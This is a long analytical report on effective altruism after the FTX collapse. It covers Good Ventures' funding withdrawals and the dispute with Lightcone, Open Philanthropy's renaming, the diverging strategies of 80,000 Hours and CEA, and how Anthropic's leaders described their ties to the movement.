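By his own account, Moskovitz expected more large donors to follow when FTX's Future Fund appeared, and thought he would no longer have to carry so much of the burden. After it collapsed, he became "quite fixated" on finding others. Having a second big donor had not protected him even before the collapse, because outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. The scandal therefore influenced his decision partly through the association with fraud and partly by leaving him once again by far the largest donor.

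Moskovitz therefore wanted other people to fund the work he was leaving and to help explain and defend it. One commenter doubted that this would protect EA's reputation, because new donors might care less than Moskovitz did about how their grants reflected on everyone else. The commenter added that reporters still described Lighthaven as an EA venue even without his money. Another observed that most of the hostile press over the previous year had been about things Good Ventures would continue to fund, above all the fear of AI catastrophe. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of criticism would continue, but expected less of it if he funded fewer controversial things.

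### Habryka's reply

Habryka set out his side at length in April 2025, when Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton interviewed him for their podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024, when he thought Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation. As he saw it, this ruled out risky grants and also good projects whose low risk took some explaining. Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they could recommend a project only if its risk was obviously low.

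The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and said that neither they nor Habryka was happy about it. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and instead sent a written response, which they read out at the end.

Statements by Berger and Moskovitz support parts of Habryka's account. When Berger announced the exits, he said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention, and that his staff would have less freedom as a result. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's description, that his decisions were having a chilling effect on people at Open Philanthropy. He had not intended this and promised to try to reduce it.

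It is much less certain how many good, safe projects lost money this way. Habryka ran one of the organisations that lost funding, and he had other complaints against Open Philanthropy. In the replies to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a reader summarised his view as being that Open Philanthropy's staff would make fine decisions if Good Ventures let them. Habryka corrected this, saying he thought Open Philanthropy did more harm than good even allowing for Good Ventures' constraints, though he was less confident about that. Another commenter objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected the claim that reputation was his main reason. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had disputed particular misreadings but confirmed the broad picture.

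Habryka also objected to how Good Ventures described its decision. If a donor leaves one cause, an organisation that works on several should still be able to get money for the others. Good Ventures had not left AI safety, yet Lightcone could not get a grant for its AI safety work. Habryka called this a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz answered that he could not get to know every grantee, so he had to exclude broadly. The two men agreed on these facts, which Good Ventures' public statement had described poorly.

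Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about what would attract other donors. Habryka thought that research on strange questions had helped win over Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, all of whom gave to AI safety or related causes. He thought the field would eventually lose money and talented people if it dropped such research. Moskovitz doubted that the research had been needed to attract these donors, and thought a less peculiar movement might have built a larger coalition. He suggested that Habryka treat the loss of his support as evidence of how these ideas looked to people whose help Habryka wanted. Neither could test his claim, because nobody knows which donors a different movement would have attracted.

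Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, responded to some of these criticisms in late 2024. He wrote that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had rejected a project were wrong, and that it funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but denied Habryka's claim that it avoided everything even slightly to the right. He said that money from other donors was available for such work, but that there were too few promising proposals. Habryka doubted this and thought that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do the work.

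### Lightcone, LessWrong and the workshops

Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support in two stages. It had been working on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to help donors other than Tallinn find good projects, and on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy took six months over a funding request and then refused to pay for anything except LessWrong, before he could fully explain his plans. He conceded that Tallinn was a reasonable person to pay for some of this work. After the exit in June 2024, Lightcone could no longer get Open Philanthropy funding for LessWrong either.

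Moskovitz regretted the first refusal. Habryka had been trying to bring in the additional donors Moskovitz said he wanted, and Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

In November 2024 Lightcone asked its readers for donations, saying that LessWrong and Lighthaven needed about $3 million for the following year. This shifted some of the cost from one foundation to the people who used the website and the campus. It also made Lightcone less dependent on any single donor's opinion of rationalists, although raising money from the public takes more time than getting a large grant.

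LessWrong survived, and Lightcone remained interested in how donors choose projects. *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership*, a later conversation with the writer Wolf Tivy, describes Habryka as having launched a grantmaking reform project that handles $35 million a quarter. That would be $140 million a year, far more than Lightcone had asked for. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen discusses Habryka's plan for a better version of the S-Process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for allocating grants. In the S-Process, several advisers each estimate how much good an organisation could do with successive amounts of money, a program combines their estimates into a proposed set of grants, and the donors make the final choice. No single adviser has to approve a project, so one that seems odd to most of them can still receive money if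 someone makes a strong case for it.

CFAR's workshops brought many rationalists together in the 2010s. In September 2025 CFAR announced two pilot workshops after about five years of near-hibernation. That dates the start of the lull to around 2020, two years before FTX collapsed and four years before Good Ventures' exit. Losing access to a large donor may have made a return harder, but it did not cause the lull.

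The break had a modest practical effect on newcomers. LessWrong stayed free to read, and people still came to AI safety through it. The larger change was that newcomers who later wanted to run a rationalist workshop or build a tool for the community could no longer ask the field's largest donor for money.

### The partial reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. He did not think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy could by then send many such projects to other donors.

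Berger's examples did not include Lightcone or rationalist community-building. His reversal covered two subjects that people thought Moskovitz had dropped because he was sensitive to criticism, digital minds because it sounded like science fiction and the other because of his ties to the Democratic Party. If fear of embarrassment had been the only reason for the exits, digital minds would have been an odd subject to return to first. The reversal fits better with Moskovitz's claim that he had been short of attention and conviction, although he may also have changed his mind about how the public would react.

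### Should effective altruists leave the rationalists behind?

Moskovitz had proposed a separation in June 2024. He wrote that rationalists should look for funders who sincerely shared their approach, and that they would end up with a more coherent community that did not need to be "inextricably linked" to Open Philanthropy and EA.

Later that month the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the wider trend in an EA Forum post, *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish*. He distinguished the Rationalist community, with its centre in Berkeley, its jargon and its customs, from rationality in the ordinary sense of using evidence and being willing to change one's mind. He understood that people might avoid the community because they disliked how its members argued or worried about bad press. But he argued that EA had taken many of its intellectual habits from the rationalists, and that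 if effective altruists stopped talking to them, somebody else would have to teach those habits. He concluded that a movement distancing itself from the rationalists should spend more on rationality.

One reader replied that nobody held the position Kulveit was attacking. A person could dislike the rationalist community and doubt that charities know how to improve other people's reasoning, but still want to reason well. The reader also thought that rationalists were often not very rational in practice and too open to racism and sexism. Kulveit accepted that almost nobody opposes clear thinking, but he feared that people would neglect it by accident once they had cut ties with the group that cared about it most.

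Others were glad to see effective altruists and rationalists part. One long-standing effective altruist said his habits of thought came from scientific scepticism, the tradition of debunking pseudoscience, and denied that EA had ever depended on LessWrong. Another wrote in 2025 that the rationalists made effective altruists less rational, so a break would be a small victory for rationality.

Jeyapragasan's remark that university AI safety groups taught careful reasoning less than EA groups did gives Kulveit's worry some support. The AI safety groups had limited time with busy students and spent it on AI, without setting out to reject rationality. A course without the rationalist label could still include an hour on how to weigh evidence if someone decided it was worth the time.

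### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its director of communications explained why in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). For most of its history the organisation had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and many outsiders thought the two were the same. It now advised many other donors and wanted a name that made this clearer.

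Open Philanthropy also had lesser reasons to change its name. People often confused it with better-known organisations. The word "Open" had referred partly to its unusual transparency, which included publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. It had given up much of that transparency as it grew. In February 2025 its leaders decided to look for another name but to keep the old one if they found nothing better. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient". The "co" stands for working with donors and grantees, and "efficient" for the organisation's focus on cost-effectiveness.

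The figures support the main reason for the renaming. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and had already directed more than twice that in 2025. Habryka had estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. If he was roughly right, other donors supplied at least a seventh of the total in 2024, a substantial share.

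AI safety had not necessarily found many new donors. The two shared funds that Berger described in most detail were for reducing lead poisoning and speeding up economic growth, and each had raised more than $100 million. Muehlhauser did report that Open Philanthropy had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organisations working on catastrophic risks within a year, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. But a field such as AI safety could still depend heavily on Good Ventures while Coefficient Giving as a whole became less dependent on it.

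Some of the press read the new name as an attempt to loosen the tie to effective altruism. There is some support for this reading. Neither announcement mentions the movement, although Open Philanthropy had been its largest funder. The organisation's director of communications had joined in the summer of 2024 to rethink how it presented itself, at a time when Moskovitz was publicly worrying about the movement's image. She wanted a website that would make sense to readers "less steeped in our way of thinking". The name "Open Philanthropy" had also attracted suspicion in Washington since Politico's articles on Horizon, and a new name might avoid that.

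Open Philanthropy's name had never mentioned EA, so changing it did not remove an EA label. The new name, Coefficient Giving, contains the word "efficient", which suggests that the funder was not trying hard to escape from EA. It still chose causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable they were, a method taught in introductory EA courses. It kept a fund for effective giving and careers, and it had also openly handed its EA student groups to CEA.

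The documents therefore support the stated reason but do not prove the press's interpretation. Concern about reputation may have been one of several motives. The instructions to the naming agency, or notes from the February meeting, would be much better evidence than the absence of two words from a press release.

Moskovitz's decision of June 2024 probably contributed to the new name in another way, by pushing Open Philanthropy to find more donors. He wanted others to share the burden of controversial grants. Berger wrote at the time that the decision had sped up Open Philanthropy's plans to work with other philanthropists, and he was already recruiting someone to lead that work. By November 2025 the partnerships team had ten people. As it sought more donors, Open Philanthropy needed a name that did not make people think only of Moskovitz.

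With the rebranding, each former programme also became a fund that outside donors can join, with a page listing contributors who agree to be named. Each fund now shows its own selection of featured grants, whereas Open Philanthropy used a single central database. Having more donors could make an AI safety programme less vulnerable to one couple's change of mind, but it could also make it harder for applicants and reporters to find out who is paying for the programme.

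## 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism: two answers from inside the movement

In early 2023 the leaders of EA's main organisations discussed whether to keep recruiting under the EA name. Two years later, 80,000 Hours and CEA published new strategies within eight days of each other. 80,000 Hours chose to concentrate on advanced AI, while CEA chose to keep its name, stay open to every cause and repair EA's reputation.

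### The working group on cause focus

In March 2023, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy set up a discussion of whether the movement should do less outreach about effective altruism in general and more about particular causes, such as AI safety. He invited Claire Zabel and James Snowden from his own organisation, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours, and William MacAskill. Another Open Philanthropy employee organised the group and reported its conclusions on the EA Forum on 10 August. He attributed the debate to the collapse of FTX, rapid progress in AI, and wider acceptance outside the movement that AI could be dangerous.

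The group met only twice, partly because its members struggled to find disagreements that would change what anyone did. Eight people then rated a list of proposals from 0 to 10 in an anonymous survey.

| Proposal | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid big media campaigns for EA under its own name for the foreseeable future | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community-building generously | 7 | 1 | 0 |
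| Much EA outreach understates its concern with existential risk, in a way that is a problem | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on existential risk | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| CEA should run only conferences about specific causes | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| CEA should take "EA" out of the EA Forum's name | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The eight leaders rated the damage to EA's name at 4.5 on average, where 5 meant moderate and 10 catastrophic. None of them wanted effective altruists to stop using the term, but seven would have kept it out of large media campaigns.

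The split over conferences was smaller than the vote suggests. Everyone preferred EA Global in its current form to no EA Global, even the three who wanted events about specific causes instead. Everyone also favoured replacing one of CEA's three annual conferences with one about existential risk or AI, mostly as an experiment.

Two of the proposals in the table were more about honesty than embarrassment over FTX. Six of the eight thought that, when recruiting, EA organisers often played down what they cared about most. That was a reason to advertise AI safety openly, regardless of what Bankman-Fried had done.

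The group had no power to decide anything, and its members viewed the movement from senior positions. A reader who worked for New York's EA group pointed out that nobody who ran local programmes had taken part. Before the group met, Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy had already begun moving towards spending a larger share of its field-building money on specific causes. The survey is good evidence of what a few influential people thought in 2023, but it does not show that their discussion caused what came later.

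### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

Bowerman became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024. On 20 March 2025 he and his colleagues announced the new strategy in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but some of its programmes had put much more work into it than others. Its leaders now thought that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, far sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also saw a limited period in which people could influence the technology, before governments settled the laws and companies settled their habits. (On its own website, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours used the looser phrase "within the next decade".)

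Programmes changed more where covering other subjects took more time away from AI. The articles changed most, because a month spent writing about nuclear weapons could not be spent on AI. Adding a global health job to the job board takes little time away from finding jobs in AI. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but warned that it might promote them less, and told readers not to expect new ones on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. It judged new articles by how much they would help AI go well, so one on engineered pandemics could still qualify.

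80,000 Hours' advisers were already prioritizing people interested in AI. According to the organization's review of 2023 to mid-2025, they received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. By mid-2025 they had become even more selective and had begun to approach talented people who might soon contribute to AI safety.

The podcast, which had covered many subjects, hired staff to produce more episodes about AI. In mid-2024, before it announced the strategy, the organisation had decided to start a video programme, which it now used for AI. Its first long film, a 34-minute video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had nearly two million views within a week. Students could now come across the argument about AI on YouTube without looking for career advice.

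Some readers were unhappy with 80,000 Hours' turn to AI. One commenter found the new direction valuable but was "deeply saddened" by the loss of the old 80,000 Hours, which had helped people who were not ready to commit to one worldview. She wanted the AI work moved to a separate organisation with a new name, so that the old name could still stand for advice about every cause. A staff member replied that a separate website was still possible, but that the real decision was how to use their existing staff and audience. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described young newcomer called the change potentially justified but objected that 80,000 Hours had not consulted the community first.

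### Priority or label

These complaints came from people who feared that EA was losing one of the main ways people joined it. Most of the evidence points to a change of priority at 80,000 Hours, although the complaints might suggest that it was leaving the movement.

80,000 Hours acted like an organisation reacting to AI progress rather than one that mainly wanted to escape EA's reputation, which would have cut its links to the movement whatever was happening in AI. It stopped writing about malaria but did not hide where its methods came from. In the announcement, it answered the question "Are EA values still important?" with "Yes!" and explained that it had used those values to choose AI. It did not mention FTX or EA's image. Its website still has a topic archive of 228 items on effective altruism, including some from 2026.

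Arden Koehler, who runs the website, gave a more detailed account in comments on the EA Forum. She had no plans to stop linking to the Forum or telling newsletter readers about EA Global, but she guessed that 80,000 Hours would bring somewhat fewer people into EA than it otherwise would have. She had abandoned an update of the site's article on building effective altruism, and the site might sometimes link to the AI safety community where it would once have linked to EA. Its new framing might also emphasise EA's style of thinking a little less, though her team had not decided. She hoped to reach older people and people interested in AI who had not liked the earlier framing.

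The recruitment message became less tied to EA, mostly as a by-product of talking more about AI. Growing the movement had never been a formal target. In an earlier Q&A, 80,000 Hours had described it as one way to help people have high-impact careers.

On 1 April 2025, twelve days after the announcement, 80,000 Hours also left Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed both it and CEA. It had announced this spin-out in December 2023 and expected to gain "more legal, financial, and reputational independence". Of the two changes, only the spin-out had a stated reason that included reputation.

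FTX's collapse may have delayed 80,000 Hours' new strategy. Howie Lempel, its previous chief executive, became interim head of Effective Ventures in Britain after the collapse and did not return. 80,000 Hours had temporary leadership for about a year and said this had made long-term planning harder.

By May 2026, 80,000 Hours described its focus as "existential-scale issues" arising from advanced AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). It listed power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological dangers that AI makes worse, and considered these the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". The five working group members who had wanted it to be more explicit had got what they asked for. The survey was anonymous, so nobody outside the group knows whether Bowerman was one of the five.

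### CEA keeps the name

According to CEA's staff page, Zachary Robinson was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy before he joined CEA as chief executive in February 2024. He had also led the American arm of Effective Ventures through the FTX crisis. The board that appointed him was open to other directions for CEA, but he rejected several of them in *Stewardship*, a strategy he published with his chief of staff on 28 March 2025 (Robinson and Howie, 2025). They wrote that CEA would not close, break up, change its name or become an AI organisation. It would take a "principles-first approach", promoting EA's way of choosing between problems instead of any one problem. Robinson had announced that approach in August 2024, so it was not a reply to 80,000 Hours.

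In 2023 most of the working group had preferred that CEA keep the name and use it quietly, but Robinson and Howie thought that silence had made things worse, because effective altruists had let their critics define them. They cited surveys by Rethink Priorities and others that found little public awareness of EA. If most people had no settled opinion of the movement, CEA still had a chance to shape their views.

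CEA also wanted effective altruists to be able to work in other institutions "without needing to hide or disguise their ideas or associations". If people with respectable jobs drop the label, those still using it in public are disproportionately people with nothing to lose, which gives the next person more reason to drop it. CEA hoped to reverse this by speaking up first.

Robinson and Howie called this the first concerted effort to make EA grow since FTX. CEA had put growth aside in 2024 to hire staff and cut costs, after its spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023. For 2025 it aimed to increase the number of people at each level of involvement by 7.5–10%. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that the increase was 20–25%, after two years of moderate decline.

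The totals combine very different activities. The percentages below are calculated from CEA's counts, because several of its published percentages do not match them. For example, CEA reported 20% growth for EAGx, its regional conferences, but the growth calculated from its counts is 13%.

| People taking part | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
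| EAGx and similar conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| Graduates of CEA's online courses | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| Graduates of introductory programmes at CEA's "pilot" universities | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Graduates of introductory programmes at other groups CEA supports | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| People who logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |

The pilot universities are a few campuses that get closer support from CEA. CEA also helped to revive the group at Stanford. The pilot universities' numbers doubled from a low base, while introductory programmes at the other groups barely grew. This suggests that CEA's support mattered more than any general return of students to EA.

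Li and colleagues measured participation in CEA's own programmes, which can rise because CEA runs more of them. One-day EA Summits drew 1,095 people in 2025, up from 409, but CEA held nine of them, up from three. A commenter added that 25% growth in one year means less if the figure often moves by 10–20%, and asked for data from more years. The growth was not simply a result of higher spending, since overall spending rose by only 0.4% once CEA excluded an office and a grantmaking fund that it had taken over. But news about AI may have brought people to EA events, as it did to AI safety courses, and the figures do not distinguish that effect from a recovery in EA's reputation.

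In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's report on 2025, Robinson wrote that the organisation's efforts to improve EA's brand outside the community had not yet had much effect. Public opinion of EA seemed to have stabilised, but he did not give CEA the main credit. CEA had wanted to expand its communications team from one person to seven, but ended the year with three. Some candidates had been nervous about working for a damaged brand.

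He saw more progress inside the community. A CEA employee had published an April Fools' Day satire of people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" to avoid admitting to the label. The satire embarrassed one reader who had been reluctant to put EA on her résumé, and she applied for a job at CEA. CEA aimed to grow by 10–15% in 2026, less than in 2025, so that staff could prepare for a larger expansion from 2027.

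CEA was also the last project remaining in Effective Ventures. It planned to leave in the first half of 2026, and one reader asked why it would still do so when all the other projects had already gone.

A former CEA employee, who had managed grants for its infrastructure fund until March 2026, thought the strategy was based on a misunderstanding of the problem. She argued that FTX had damaged trust in EA, and that better communications would not help unless the movement deserved to be trusted. She also thought building a positive story about EA conflicted with telling the truth about it. Robinson would probably accept the first point, since he has described the damage as a loss of trust that had taken years "to even partially rebuild". The second is harder to answer, because CEA's job is both to promote EA and to report on how it is doing, though it counts in CEA's favour that it published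 the poor results of its image work.

Robinson has also had to explain that EA is wider than AI. In November 2026, while the Trump administration and others were attacking the movement over its warnings about AI, AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quoted him as saying that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He pointed out that global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI, but granted that AI safety currently got the most emphasis. Funding and emphasis can differ because a large donation for malaria nets may not recruit anyone, and a student at an EA event will notice what people talk about long before she looks up where the money goes.

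### Recruiting for a cause or teaching people to choose one

Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, doubted that the two organisations could simply divide the labour, with CEA teaching people to choose a problem and 80,000 Hours helping them to work on AI. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* he described a "tidal wave" of people who had once called themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. He accepted that a specific label can get in the way of building alliances, and that nobody has to put EA first in every conversation. But AI safety had been a means of doing the most good, and he feared that people who stopped asking how to do good would forget why they had chosen to work on it.

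Reardon gave 80,000 Hours as the clearest example. It had always helped people compare problems, he wrote, and was now in effect telling them that "the analysis is done". He thought losing that help would matter even within AI, because someone who joins "AI safety" without asking what matters most might spend a career preventing petty scams, which would do little for humanity's long-term future.

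He also worried about organisations that soften their message to attract impressive people. He criticised a summary reading on BlueDot's course because it covered discrimination, copyright and malfunctioning cars before the dangers he considered serious. More than once he had met graduates of the course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. An organisation may plan to win influence first and use it against the largest risks later, but by then its staff may have changed, or grown used to the approval of people with other concerns. A reader added that an organisation could fail in a simpler way, by keeping its aims but always wanting a little more influence and waiting too long to use it.

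Much of this rests on impressions. Reardon opened with a story, which he labelled as fictionalised, about a retreat where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian and a talk on earning to give was poorly received. His meetings with BlueDot graduates were real, but nobody knows how typical those graduates were. BlueDot did tell applicants in 2024 that its alignment course concentrated on catastrophic risks.

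The usual defence of direct recruitment is that it is more honest. Reardon himself made the argument that EA programmes had long counted moves into AI as their main success, so advertising AI simply tells students what the organisers want. Six of the eight people in the working group had said something similar about EA outreach in 2023. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours told readers after the announcement that an explicit focus would hopefully make its website more "clear and transparent" about its views. The strongest support for this defence comes from the former president of Columbia's EA group, who had encouraged only the students who chose AI.

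Reardon replied that this defence assumes the point in dispute. If organisers want people to do the most good, a student with a gift for helping animals might do more good by using it than by moving into AI. Organisers might also be wrong about AI, and would want students who could tell them so.

The honesty argument addresses the complaint that EA groups misled people, but advertising honestly does not teach anyone to compare problems. Recruiting for AI does not guarantee honesty either. A course that attracts people concerned about copyright while its organisers are thinking about extinction repeats the fault of the old EA groups under a different name. Reardon's case also has a gap, because it depends on the older programmes having taught people to choose. At Columbia, by the former president's account, they had mostly taught students which answer would please the organisers.

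Koehler shared several of Reardon's worries but disputed his account of her organisation. She wrote that 80,000 Hours had always needed a more measurable target than "the good". That target had once been career changes of many kinds and was now careers that help AI go well. She added that the analysis was "not done", and that Bowerman had recently spent several weeks on which AI problems should have the most people working on them, comparing AI-assisted coups, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the welfare of AI systems.

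Her reply shows that 80,000 Hours still sets priorities within AI. It is less convincing about other causes, because the organisation had said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers in them and would need strong reasons to change direction. A reader who wants to compare AI with factory farming can still use the old articles and the career guide, but the comparison will slowly go out of date. The guide teaches readers how to choose, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, the new edition also includes a chapter on why 80,000 Hours considers AI the most pressing issue facing society.

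CEA's growth makes the loss smaller. About 1,700 people finished its online courses or the introductory programmes it counted in 2025, though some may have been counted twice. They had to find those courses separately, and a student who goes straight from a video to an AI fellowship may never see a reason to look for them. Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, has said that he runs it as he once ran an EA group, to inform people and let them decide. If he succeeds, students can learn to choose inside an AI programme too. To test this, someone would have to follow graduates of both kinds of programme for several years and record whether they could explain their choice and whether they changed it when the evidence changed.

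The difference matters most for people who could do harm by accident. 80,000 Hours gave working at an AI company as an example. Koehler worried about people taking any job with "AI safety" in its name without asking what it would achieve. Her team wants visitors to the website to learn that AI may transform the world, think about impact as effective altruists do, and move into a better job. She had not decided which of these should come first, and expected some visitors to leave because they did not want to hear all three.

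## Anthropic's leaders and the question of who counts as an effective altruist

Among individuals asked about their ties to EA, the leaders of Anthropic gave the most disputed answers. Former OpenAI employees founded the AI company, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Some of its leaders had given to EA charities and lived with one of the movement's organisers, and the company had taken investment from EA donors. By 2025 Anthropic's leaders were telling journalists that they were not affiliated with EA.

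### Family, money and a trust

Anthropic's closest tie to effective altruism is through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later Open Philanthropy. He once roomed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and is married to Dario's sister Daniela, the company's president (AFP explainer in The Standard, October 2026). Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with safety strategy. Anthropic did not announce the hire, and Fortune (2025) reported it a month later, after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

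The Amodeis also had their own ties to effective altruism. Both began giving to GiveWell in their twenties, and Dario wrote a guest post for its blog. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions while he and Karnofsky shared a house. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps write the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, was the 67th to sign. She was once married to William MacAskill. She and Dario signed more than ten years ago, when the movement was small and mostly concerned with global poverty, but Askell still mentions the pledge on her website.

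Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of the biggest funders of EA causes, were early investors in Anthropic. Investors expect a return, so their investments are weaker evidence of a common mission than grants would be. But the investments gave people around the movement a large stake in the company's success. One commenter on the EA Forum guessed in 2025 that shares held by people sympathetic to EA might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion, or more.

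Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that is supposed to hold it to its mission. In March 2025 the trust had three members with some link to EA. Zachary Robinson was the chief executive of CEA, and Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long funded. Bahl's link is the weakest, since she worked in global health before EA existed and GiveWell's funding doesn't make Evidence Action part of the movement.

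These appointments are better evidence of whom the founders trusted than of EA's power over Anthropic. Critics took them as a sign that EA had real power there, but the company's October 2026 prospectus suggests that it had less than they thought. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left.

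The founders' plans for their money also resemble EA's ideas. In an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had promised shares worth billions of dollars and that the company was matching their donations, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. But rich people gave away fortunes long before EA existed, and Amodei's examples of successful giving were the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's HIV programme.

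### What they told reporters

When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in March 2025, she said she was "not the expert" on it. She added, "I don't identify with that terminology", and said her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but EA was "not a theme of the organization".

Eighteen months later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) repeated parts of both answers. It reported that Anthropic had been working to distance itself from the movement and that Dario Amodei had insisted in interviews, including one with Vanity Fair, that he was not a member. He was still saying so in October 2026. By then, Trump administration officials were using his ties to EA against him.

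Daniela Amodei gave a fuller answer in a later magazine profile. She compared herself to people who overlap with a political ideology in some ways but "don't have a political affiliation". Some readers on the EA Forum found this more accurate than her answer to Wired. One suspected she had changed her answer because so many people had laughed at the first one.

### The complaint from effective altruists

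Soon after the Wired article appeared, an effective altruist listed most of these ties on the EA Forum and called it dishonest to suggest that they were weak. The author did not expect the Amodeis to call themselves effective altruists, or want Anthropic to present itself as an EA company, but thought they could have said that EA's principles motivated many people there. The author now trusted Anthropic less, reasoning that a company that is evasive about easily checked facts may also be evasive when more is at stake.

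One commenter, concerned about fairness to the movement, argued that Anthropic had drawn staff and money from a community that other people maintained, and that fewer people would bother to maintain it if those who benefit never acknowledge it. Robinson, who sat on Anthropic's trust, had just made a related argument in CEA's new strategy.

Another commenter quoted a 2017 wedding website, apparently written by Daniela Amodei, which described her and Karnofsky as excited about effective altruism. Several readers thought quoting it was unfair. One, who had tried to recruit leaders for EA organisations, said a fair number had refused because they didn't want people on the EA Forum criticising their personal lives. Others answered that the president of a leading AI company holds unusual power, so the public has an interest in what she believes, and that hundreds of guests may read a wedding website.

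An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist said in the same discussion that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than an actual EA organisation. The employee knew many colleagues who used the label, and said the quotes in Wired, taken alone, gave "a pretty misleading picture". But the employee also thought readers were being uncharitable, since it is hard to look good when a journalist searches your past for the most hypocritical thing you ever said.

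### Why a company might keep its distance

When a company advertises its ties to a movement, the company's failures can damage the movement too, as Bankman-Fried's promotion of EA had shown. One effective altruist recalled on the EA Forum that several people had been privately upset that he used EA for publicity. The same writer thought Anthropic's approach was safer for both sides. If the company has a scandal, effective altruists will be glad that its founders never claimed to act in their name.

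The Amodeis also disagree with many effective altruists, some of whom are among Anthropic's harshest critics. These critics object that the company builds increasingly powerful systems while warning of the danger. One commenter wanted EA Global to stop welcoming Anthropic and 80,000 Hours to stop listing its jobs. An executive who hears this from self-described effective altruists may well feel that the name no longer describes her, whatever she thought of it in 2017.

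These are good reasons not to use the label, but they do not justify letting people think the ties are slight. Keeping quiet about the ties also does not reduce the conflict of interest. If a good deal of EA's future funding depends on Anthropic's share price, officials should be somewhat wary when effective altruists advise them on how to regulate AI companies, and they can only do that if they know about the connection.

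### Which answers were misleading

| Answer | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei is "not the expert" on EA | Being married to an expert doesn't make her one | She had followed the movement for years, and the reply suggests that she knows little about it |
| She doesn't "identify with that terminology" | Only she can say how she identifies | It does not address the company's ties |
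| EA is "a bit of an outdated term" | Some people in AI safety had stopped using it | CEA still used it for its conferences, groups and website |
| EA is "not a theme of the organization" (Askell) | Most of the work at a large AI company has nothing to do with EA | Many staff identified with EA, and CEA's chief executive sat on the trust |
| Dario Amodei is not a member | EA has no membership to hold, and his pledge was old | He had been among its earliest supporters |
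| Daniela Amodei overlaps with EA but has no affiliation | It admits that they have ideas in common | It leaves out the personal and financial ties |

None of these answers is plainly false. Daniela Amodei's description of the term as "outdated" comes closest, given how much CEA still used the term. But she offered that description as an impression, and Matt Reardon, who wanted people to keep the name, also saw many of his acquaintances dropping it.

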